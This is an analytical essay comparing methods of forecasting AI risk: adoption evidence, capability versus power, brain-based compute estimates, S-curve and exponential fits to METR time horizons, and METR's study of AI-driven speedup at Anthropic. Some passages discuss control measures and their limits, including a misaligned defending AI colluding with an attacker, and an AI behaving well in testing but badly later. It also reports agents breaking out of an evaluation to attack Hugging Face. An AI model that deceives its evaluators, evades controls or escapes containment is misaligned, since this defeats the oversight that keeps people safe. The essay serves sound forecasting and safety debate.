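A tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis shows why caution is reasonable. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

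Outside such fields, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from the most careful adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Shortly before the group wrote its reply, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler". The operators took Grok down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. Doctors have also started using AI without waiting for hospitals to buy a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, along with high figures for lawyers, programmers and government staff, and says all of these numbers will only rise.

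Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many such statistics count trivial uses. In AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. The two sides therefore disagree about the present as well as the future, which weakens the argument for relying on present facts because they are easy to check.

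The claim that current adoption is a floor is plausible, but it predicts only the direction of change, not the speed. A rise from 11% to 12% would fit it as well as a rise from 11% to 50%. The stronger part of the reply is about who adopts AI. In the AI Futures scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have it, so slow adoption by hospitals is poor evidence about them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

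### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people dominate the planet because of their technology, since human brains have barely changed from prehistoric times. The fear is that rising capability will lead to rising power, and then to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it uses that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power.

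They think this is possible for several reasons. They argue that in most work, an AI system acting alone will not be much more capable than people using AI. Chess is an exception because raw speed decides it, and they think few important tasks resemble chess. Engineers also have many options between approving every action and trusting the system completely. They can audit the system before release, monitor it while it runs, install circuit breakers that stop it at set limits, make its actions reversible, and give it only the access its task requires, a security principle called *least privilege*.

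Owners also have an incentive to shut down systems that misbehave. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system might still behave well in testing and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an important engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level. For systems well beyond that, it thinks espionage is the better comparison, where even an agency with excellent computer security must worry about disloyal staff. If the AI defending a network is also misaligned, it may strike a deal with the attacker.

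The distinction between capability and power seems to protect people more in some fields than in others. An AI system can't spend money or order chemicals unless somebody provides an account, so capability alone doesn't give it power there. In hacking the two are nearly the same, because the skill consists of gaining access that nobody granted.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise primarily from deployment rather than development. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't fit that claim, because it began when agents broke out of a developer's own evaluation, though the minimal damage is consistent with their confidence in defences elsewhere.

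### A limit that lasted

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a recurring gap between capability and reliability was a major barrier to useful AI agents. Ten months later, they and Stephan Rabanser published a paper that set out to quantify the gap. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes their proposal that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind accuracy.

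This limit matters because small error rates compound over long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins a 50-step job, its chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A business would hesitate to trust that agent with its accounts, even though the agent gets nearly every step right.

But AI's unreliability protects people's jobs much more than it protects people from attackers. If an attack works only 10% of the time and the attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Attackers can't always retry, since a failed attempt may alert the defender, and an error in making a biological weapon could kill the person making it. But when failure has few consequences for the attacker, today's error rate is the wrong measure of how safe people are.

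### The forecast inside the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is partly a description of current AI, partly a prediction about the foreseeable future and partly a recommendation. They predict that economic transformation will take decades. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, or outperform trained persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025.

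These forecasts extend a historical pattern in which electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change economies. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI belongs with those technologies, because the impacts may be gradual only at first. I find the logic persuasive, since both sides predict a slow start and seeing one wouldn't show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

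*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, clarifies where the argument from slow adoption applies. It responds to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, an essay from the same month in which the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the writers' earlier account of jobs but rejected their account of danger. According to the paper, an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Its case for optimism about misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence.

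Their evidence for that balance comes from software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have far exceeded unaided human experts for years and are free to download. Defenders have gained a lot from them because they know their own systems best. But Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a while, that AI might do so again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. This position is much less reassuring than "adoption is slow", and it means that the speed of capability growth matters to their argument after all, at least for security, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare.

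In a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He wrote in his slides (Narayanan, 2026) that he is not especially worried about that possibility. The pair had given their reason in 2025, arguing that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system, such as regulation or the time an experiment takes.

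The condition is hard to apply because Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents don't predict a discontinuity either. The AI Futures Project expects a continuous but very steep curve, so observers need to know how steep a curve would count against the framework. METR found that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. This speedup could be the beginning of what the AI Futures Project expects, or the gradual automation that Narayanan and Kapoor have long predicted.

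Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, in *At a glance*, includes two very different kinds of claim. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", published in August 2026, describes current systems based on two case studies. "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", published that June, also makes a prediction. That prediction requires a theory of what software engineers do and how firms change, which no test of a current coding agent can supply.

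### Harms that have already happened

People who judge AI risk by current systems often also complain that talk of future systems draws attention away from present problems. Salvaggio points out that biased automated decisions are neither new nor solved, and he thinks talk of AGI makes matters worse. People who hear that today's chatbots are six to ten years from superhuman intellect may assume that they are already reliable enough for limited use in places where they are not. He thinks talk of deceptive machines can also obscure companies' role in choosing a system's goals. He would like AI policy to learn from the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and led manufacturers to change how they built cars. His evidence is mostly what he has heard at conferences and in policy discussions, so the effect on public trust is a reasonable suspicion that still needs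 to be measured.

Brookings argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited time and money on urgent problems, although they must eventually face existential ones. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, writing that if AI is normal technology, then inequality, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than the catastrophic risks.

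Some of these harms are as speculative as the ones they are supposed to outrank. The AI Futures Project observes, for example, that nobody has a precise model of whether AI will damage social trust. That objection doesn't apply to the sepsis tool, which failed real patients. The argument from present harms is much stronger when it relies on cases like that one.

The AI Futures Project also denies that catastrophic risk has taken the resources. By its estimate, papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It compares more than 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft in 2024 with perhaps 125 researchers on catastrophic risk at all companies combined. The figure of 125 is a rough estimate, a quarter of an outside projection of 500 researchers worldwide, but the true number would have to be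 about three times as high to change the comparison.

Salvaggio is mainly concerned with the attention of ministers and journalists, which counts of papers and staff don't measure. He believes that people worried about extinction have persuaded lawmakers more effectively than the sceptics have, partly because decades of science fiction prepared the audience. Both could be right, since one side could have most of the researchers while the other gets more of the headlines. Time spent on one problem also doesn't always take time away from the other. Brookings itself suggests that work on the misalignment of today's models may provide clues for dealing with more capable ones.

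## The case for judging risk by how hard the remaining tasks are

A third approach is to start from tasks that AI systems can't yet do, rather than those they already attempt, as snapshot and trend judgements do. The forecaster estimates how much computing power, how much data and what kind of learning each task would require. Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argued for this approach in March 2025. He accepts that extrapolation often works better where AI already has some minimal competence. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, where forecasters have no useful trend to extrapolate.

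The Remote Labor Index illustrates the problem. When Erdil was writing, there was no good benchmark for remote work. The index came out late that year, with a best score of 2.5%. If the best agent of two years earlier would have scored zero, a straight line through those two points would reach 100% after another 78 years. Yet eight months later the best score was 16.1%. Extrapolation becomes more useful once there are several scores above the floor, but anyone who needed a forecast in early 2025 had to use another method.

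### Forecasts that missed new abilities

Erdil collects cases in which experts assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many jobs computers could take over, reasoning that a computer can do only what a programmer can specify in rules covering every contingency. Within a decade, language models were doing many tasks that nobody had specified this way, and nobody fully understood how the models did them.

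Economists then began calling AI systems "prediction machines". The label suited the years from 2012 to 2019, when the dominant method was supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answer. It was much less apt for the generative systems that followed. Erdil also reproduces a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, listing what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

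His most recent target is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's sum starts with the 20% of tasks, measured by wages, that language models could affect. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, and would save about 15% of the cost of each one:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better" (large language models). He objects to keeping the first number, the share of tasks AI affects, at its 2023 level for a decade. If AI came to affect 60% of tasks, the same calculation would give 2.1%, and cheaper or more capable systems would also raise the other two numbers.

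These examples are evidence against relying on snapshots more than against relying on trend lines. Frey, Osborne and Ng described what kinds of things AI could do, without fitting a growth rate to a series of measurements. Erdil's only real example of extrapolating a rate is the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. If an expert answered "a tenth of the way", the rest would take another 180 years at the same rate, and Hanson's result was a century or longer. But he was extrapolating from experts' opinions about progress, which are much weaker data than METR's timed tasks.

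### From the brain to a probability

Erdil uses the human brain as proof that tasks beyond current AI can be solved. He estimates that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has performed about 10^24 operations of "training". A neural network trained with that much computation, and as much data as a person takes in over those years, should be able to learn whatever a person can, provided its learning algorithm is as good as the brain's.

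Developers already have the computing power, since the largest training runs passed 10^24 operations in about 2023, and for most tasks they have the data. Erdil concludes that they lack the algorithm. He sets upper limits on how hard it is to find. The instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, so the algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes. Evolution found it by trial and error, and physical limits on how much useful computation evolution could have done imply that its search took far fewer than 10^45 operations.

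AI developers, by his estimate, have so far spent somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total. He expects that total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. To turn this into a probability he assumes a *log-uniform* distribution, meaning that every tenfold increase in computation, from today's total up to 10^45, is equally likely to be the one that produces the algorithm. A thousandfold increase is three of these steps. Starting from 10^30 there are 15 steps in all, so

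P(success by 2030) = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this estimate to 10% because the model may be wrong. He then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, because developers don't need an algorithm as good as the brain's. They can make up for a worse one with more computing power, and spread the cost of training over every copy of the AI.

### What the log-uniform assumption does

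The answer depends a good deal on the ends of the range. The first two rows of the table use Erdil's own figures, and the upper limits in the other two rows are invented.

| Operations spent so far | Upper limit of the search | Chance that the next thousandfold increase succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^45 | 20% |
| 10^26 | 10^45 | 16% |
| 10^30 | 10^36 | 50% |
| 10^30 | 10^60 | 10% |

There are arguments for both invented limits. Engineers can plan and copy each other's work, which evolution can't, so they might need far less computation than evolution did. But evolution may have been lucky. People exist to ask the question only because the search succeeded on this planet, and a typical search might take much longer.

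The shape of the distribution matters even more than its ends. Spreading the probability evenly over the operations themselves gives a chance of about one in a trillion by 2030. That choice is hard to defend, because it puts 90% of the probability between 10^44 and 10^45. Erdil's choice, to spread it evenly over tenfold steps, is a sensible way to express ignorance about an order of magnitude, but the 20% comes mostly from that choice and only partly from anything known about brains. Oddly, it also means that failure raises the chance assigned to each further step. If the thousandfold increase happens and produces nothing, the chance for the next one rises to 3/12, or 25%.

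The calculation also depends on a trend, because computation will grow a thousandfold in five years only if it keeps growing about fourfold a year. Limits on chips, power or money could prevent that.

Other forecasts based on the brain have given very different dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected strong AI for about 2010, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the method "The Trick That Never Works" in the subtitle of his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations per second, applied Moore's Law and arrived at 2029. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*.

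Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance by 2031 is very close to Erdil's discounted 10% by 2030, although Erdil presents his as a reason to expect fast progress and critics now remember hers as too slow. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the current boom and the importance of scale, but writes that her central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

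### Missing ingredients

The computer scientist Yann LeCun also compares AI with the brain and finds AI's learning method inadequate, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about today's systems. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta in 2025, as reported in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

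Language models predict raw text, but LeCun wants a system that first compresses what it sees and hears into a more abstract description, discarding irrelevant detail, and then predicts at that level. His design, called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), would learn a *world model* by observation, which an agent could use to work out what an action will do before trying it. A second system would run alongside it, learning by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*) and applying the lessons to new situations. A good world model could reduce the number of trials. Meta built a version of JEPA called V-JEPA 2, and a robot using it followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend such planning from short physical tasks to abstract ones such as entering a new market.

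Driving illustrates how much more practice AI needs than people do. Florida requires 50 hours of supervised driving before a learner can get a licence. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, or about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, plus billions of simulated miles. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since a learner driver has already spent 16 years watching objects move. Erdil's point about copies also applies, because Waymo only has to drive those miles once and can then put the result in every car. Slow learning is a much bigger handicap where each workplace is different and supplies only a few examples.

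A related weakness of language models is that they don't learn from their work the way an employee does over a year in a job. After training a model, developers freeze its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. A user can still correct the model, and the model can keep written notes, but neither changes the weights. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy both gave this weakness as a main reason for expecting AGI later than the AI companies did.

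As Transformer notes, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The sceptics point out that people learn on the job and language models don't, but this doesn't show that a given job requires such learning. The distinction matters a lot for risk assessment. Managing a client relationship for five years probably requires learning on the job, but breaking into a company's servers may not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had solved the problem of getting models to learn this way.

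The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment reveal. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will pass human level. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that AI will keep getting smarter, but it doesn't address the time experiments take. This could hold back a very intelligent system far more in medicine than in software, where a test may take seconds.

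### If a new paradigm is needed

Alexander has a better reply to LeCun in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long it would take for something to replace them. That depends on how much of the current approach has to be replaced. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, so on his view AGI requires a discovery about as large as the *transformer*, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which may require a bigger change.

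Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years can be expected to last about T more. Like Gott's rule, it gives a 25% chance that a replacement will arrive within T/3 years and a 50% chance within T years.

| Discovery to be matched | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
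| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | about 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander gives the first two rows. The third applies his rule to an earlier landmark on his list, an early form of neural network. He considers it unlikely that AGI will have so little in common with current systems, because the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. But if he is wrong, his rule shortens the sceptics' timeline by much less.

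He expects little delay between discovery and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He also thinks AI companies have little reason to risk an untested design while the present one keeps improving. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and progress would resume where it left off. For that reason, he still considers extrapolating from current language models the best way to forecast.

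The estimate of a few months is the weakest part of this argument. On Alexander's own list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning. The field now has vastly more researchers and computing power, which is a good reason to expect a shorter wait, but it doesn't show that someone has already had the right idea. Lindy's Law also gives the chance of only one discovery of a certain size, and AGI might need two. Still, Alexander's main conclusion survives these objections. Even if language models can't reach AGI, concluding that AGI is far away requires a separate estimate of how hard the next method is to find.

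### Fearing AI without trusting smooth trends

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated how AI progress would unfold with Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published their discussion that November (MIRI, 2021). Both took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about whether anyone would foresee it from a graph of AI progress.

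Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would give people a period of visibly extraordinary growth before the most extreme changes. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) exchange about this forecast, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

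Yudkowsky's reason is that a small change in a mechanism can have an enormous effect when it crosses a threshold. In a nuclear pile, if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of what it was. If they produce 1,001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could behave the same way. He also points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

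Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could bring out abilities that selection had not yet developed. He argued that AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they would find such easy gains early. He also expects sudden jumps mainly in neglected fields, because when many people compete for high stakes, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go even though it used mostly familiar techniques.

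In their November conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky tested these views on EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. They discussed an outside estimate that an earlier system would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Yudkowsky at first thought that such a jump, if real, refuted Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary, especially in an area where few people worked.

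Christiano said he predicts how well AI will work from "how well things work right now" and how fast it is improving, and he offered to bet on almost any question about machine learning. Yudkowsky thinks the future is mostly unpredictable, so he found it hard to name an event on which they clearly differed, apart from a later disagreement about mathematics olympiads, and this makes his view hard to test. The ECI's fairly steady rise since 2024 fits Christiano's forecasting method, but it is weaker evidence against someone who accepts that some measures will look continuous right up to the end.

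For the same reason, a flattening of METR's curve would do little to reassure Yudkowsky. His fear isn't based on the curve, so critics who show that trend lines are unreliable have answered Amodei's argument but not Yudkowsky's.

### Measuring difficulty

Some inputs to a difficulty estimate are much more uncertain than others. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times Erdil's, a gap that developers close in about 20 months at fourfold growth a year. The total computation used so far is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, or between six and seven years of growth at that rate. The computation needed to find the right algorithm is uncertain by a factor of 10^15, or 25 years of growth. Better neuroscience would therefore improve Erdil's forecast only slightly unless it also revealed how the brain learns.

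There is no unit for measuring LeCun's missing ingredient, so nobody can say what fraction of a world model a language model has, or how many more discoveries would complete one. The closest measure is *sample efficiency*, the amount of experience a system needs before it performs a new task well, which researchers can compare directly with what people need. EfficientZero's 100,000 frames were one such measurement, for Atari games. But Christiano thought that learning the games so quickly had little to do with how people learn them, and little economic relevance, so even a good score on them is weak evidence of how soon a model could learn an office job.

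## Whether the growth will continue

A difficulty estimate is most useful where forecasters have no trend to extend. For software work they can extend METR's time horizon, but they disagree about how much longer it can keep growing exponentially. The most detailed argument that this growth will end early is in the University of Pennsylvania preprint that Hammond considers debunked.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an *S-curve* (or *sigmoid*) to them. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Theirs is

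h(d) = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. δ₁ and δ₂ set how steeply the curve rises and when. Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down at the *inflection point*, where δ₁d + δ₂ is zero. Since σ(0) is one half, the curve is then halfway to its ceiling.

METR had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out and about midway between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes and o3 a somewhat shorter one. A curve that fits both models must therefore have been near two hours at its inflection point, which puts its ceiling at roughly four hours.

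The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. That makes the typical error about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential. The units must be minutes, because no horizon in the data came near 18 hours. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into the gap. They measured both errors on the data used to fit the curves, their curve has an extra parameter, and METR's method doesn't try to minimise errors in minutes. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

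### Errors in minutes, errors in doublings

METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve is fitted to minimise errors in raw time. This difference strongly affects whether the forecast shows growth continuing.

Suppose a curve puts GPT-4 at 2 minutes when it should be 4, and GPT-5 at 151 minutes when it should be 137. In minutes, the squared errors are 4 and 196, so the GPT-5 error counts 49 times as much. In logarithms, the curve is off by one doubling for GPT-4 and about a seventh of a doubling for GPT-5, so after squaring, the GPT-4 error counts about 50 times as much.

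A handful of models released since late 2024 determine the shape of a curve fitted to raw minutes, and data from the five years before that have almost no effect on it. The values for those recent models happened to rise in a nearly straight line, which is also what the middle of an S-curve looks like.

A logarithmic fit seems better here, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. But a logarithmic fit gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5, although developers now train models very differently.

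Anthropic released Opus 4.6 just as the paper appeared, and METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, three times the S-curve's ceiling. The comparison is slightly unfair because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. That change and the later correction raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to about 3 hours, and the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to a little over 5 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so this one noisy result made the fitted curve look very unlikely but didn't quite rule it out. The estimates of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview make the curve much harder to defend.

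A later S-curve with a higher ceiling survives all of this. If an S-curve and an exponential start out the same, then

S-curve / exponential = 1 − h/γ

where h is the S-curve's current height. With a ceiling of 120 hours, a model at 12 hours would be only 10% below the exponential, and nobody could detect a 10% difference in a measurement whose interval spans a factor of 13.

Opus 4.6 also fit METR's original trend poorly. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours gives 5.4 hours after six months. The measured value was more than twice that, so if it is evidence against the plateau, it is also evidence, though weaker, against the old growth rate.

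### When technologies multiply

The simple S-curve gets most of the attention, but the same paper contains a more interesting model. Ge and colleagues treat a model's horizon as the product of a base ability and a *reasoning* ability, meaning what a model gains when developers train it to work through intermediate steps before answering, as OpenAI first did with o1:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

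Each ability follows its own S-curve. Because the abilities multiply together, a newer one can keep the total growing after an older one has matured. The researchers date the inflection point in base ability to 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the one in reasoning to 6 June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, assuming nobody finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

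They also prove a general result about several technologies whose effects multiply and which mature at regular intervals. Capability grows exponentially until the first technology matures, then its growth rate falls each time another matures, and it flattens after the last. Taken literally, this predicts gradual slowing, but growth in METR's time horizon sped up when reasoning models arrived. Their fitted model avoids this problem by counting the effect of reasoning only for AI models trained to use it.

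This model fits the data worse than the plain S-curve, with a mean squared error of 203.69, and the researchers say its multiplicative assumption still needs a lot of testing. But it shows that anyone who extends METR's line is assuming new methods will keep arriving on time. METR's tasks can't show whether they did after July 2026, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at its usual rate in September 2026, which is mild evidence against a plateau.

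### Seven more years

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but he objects to people who assume the flattening is imminent. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar power year after year. He puts Ge and colleagues at the top of his list of such forecasters.

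He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. His other example, the airspeed record, did level off. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, each with its own limit, and the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. This is the pattern Ge and colleagues have in mind.

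Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process. An engineer could have worked out where ramjets would stop. For anyone who considers AI progress a complete mystery, he recommends Lindy's Law. He dates the current era of scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts at least another two years is then 7/(7 + 2), and the chance that it doesn't is

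1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

This is the same distribution as Gott's rule. Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven is the median, the value of y at which 7/(7 + y) equals one half. The mean is the area under the survival curve,

∫ 7/(7 + y) dy = 7 ln(1 + y/7)

which grows without limit as y increases, so the mean is infinite. The rule gives the trend a 1% chance of lasting another 693 years, which is absurd for something that doubles every few months.

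The rule also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages. A seven-year-old trend has about a 13% chance of ending in its next year, and a 14-year-old trend only about 7%. That may be true of geysers, which Alexander uses to explain the idea, but a technology whose progress depends on ever larger investments probably becomes more fragile with time. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year for seven more years, training runs would be about 16,000 times as large. The rule is reasonable for the next year or two, but it greatly overestimates the chance that growth will continue beyond that.

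The start date is a bigger problem for the 22% estimate. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. The ECI's growth sped up in April 2024, and Epoch AI also finds that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% that October. If the count starts in 2024, the trend was about two years old when he wrote, and the chance of another change within two years was 1 − 2/4, or 50%. That change could be another acceleration.

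Alexander's challenge to the sceptics is still valid. Anyone who is sure that growth will stop before some dangerous level should either have a model of what will stop it or explain why they reject the default. Ge and colleagues at least offered a model.

### Testing curves on later data

A better way to choose between curves is to fit each one to early data and see how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with eight curves and four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. The researchers fitted each curve to results from the first few AI models, predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process.

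Progress had accelerated on three of the four. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several steeper curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't establish an exact rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions under which companies now train their models. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch's researchers warn that other work may not have sped up as much.

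This study is much stronger than an in-sample comparison, but it can't refute Ge and colleagues, because none of the eight curves flattens towards a ceiling. Most of them could only keep growing steadily or accelerate. Epoch's researchers and Ge and colleagues both see reasoning as the likely cause of the recent growth, but they could still disagree about how much more growth it can produce.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

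A trend could also steepen because AI has started to speed up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, lists what METR's staff could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back a few things it considered too sensitive.

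The main public result is a 1.9-fold speedup since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that the company had not released. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

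METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. On the simplest reading, if progress became twice as fast, it would have become only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. According to The Indian Express, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity is different from the whole company's progress. The gap between the two can be large. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would still take about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50).

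Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

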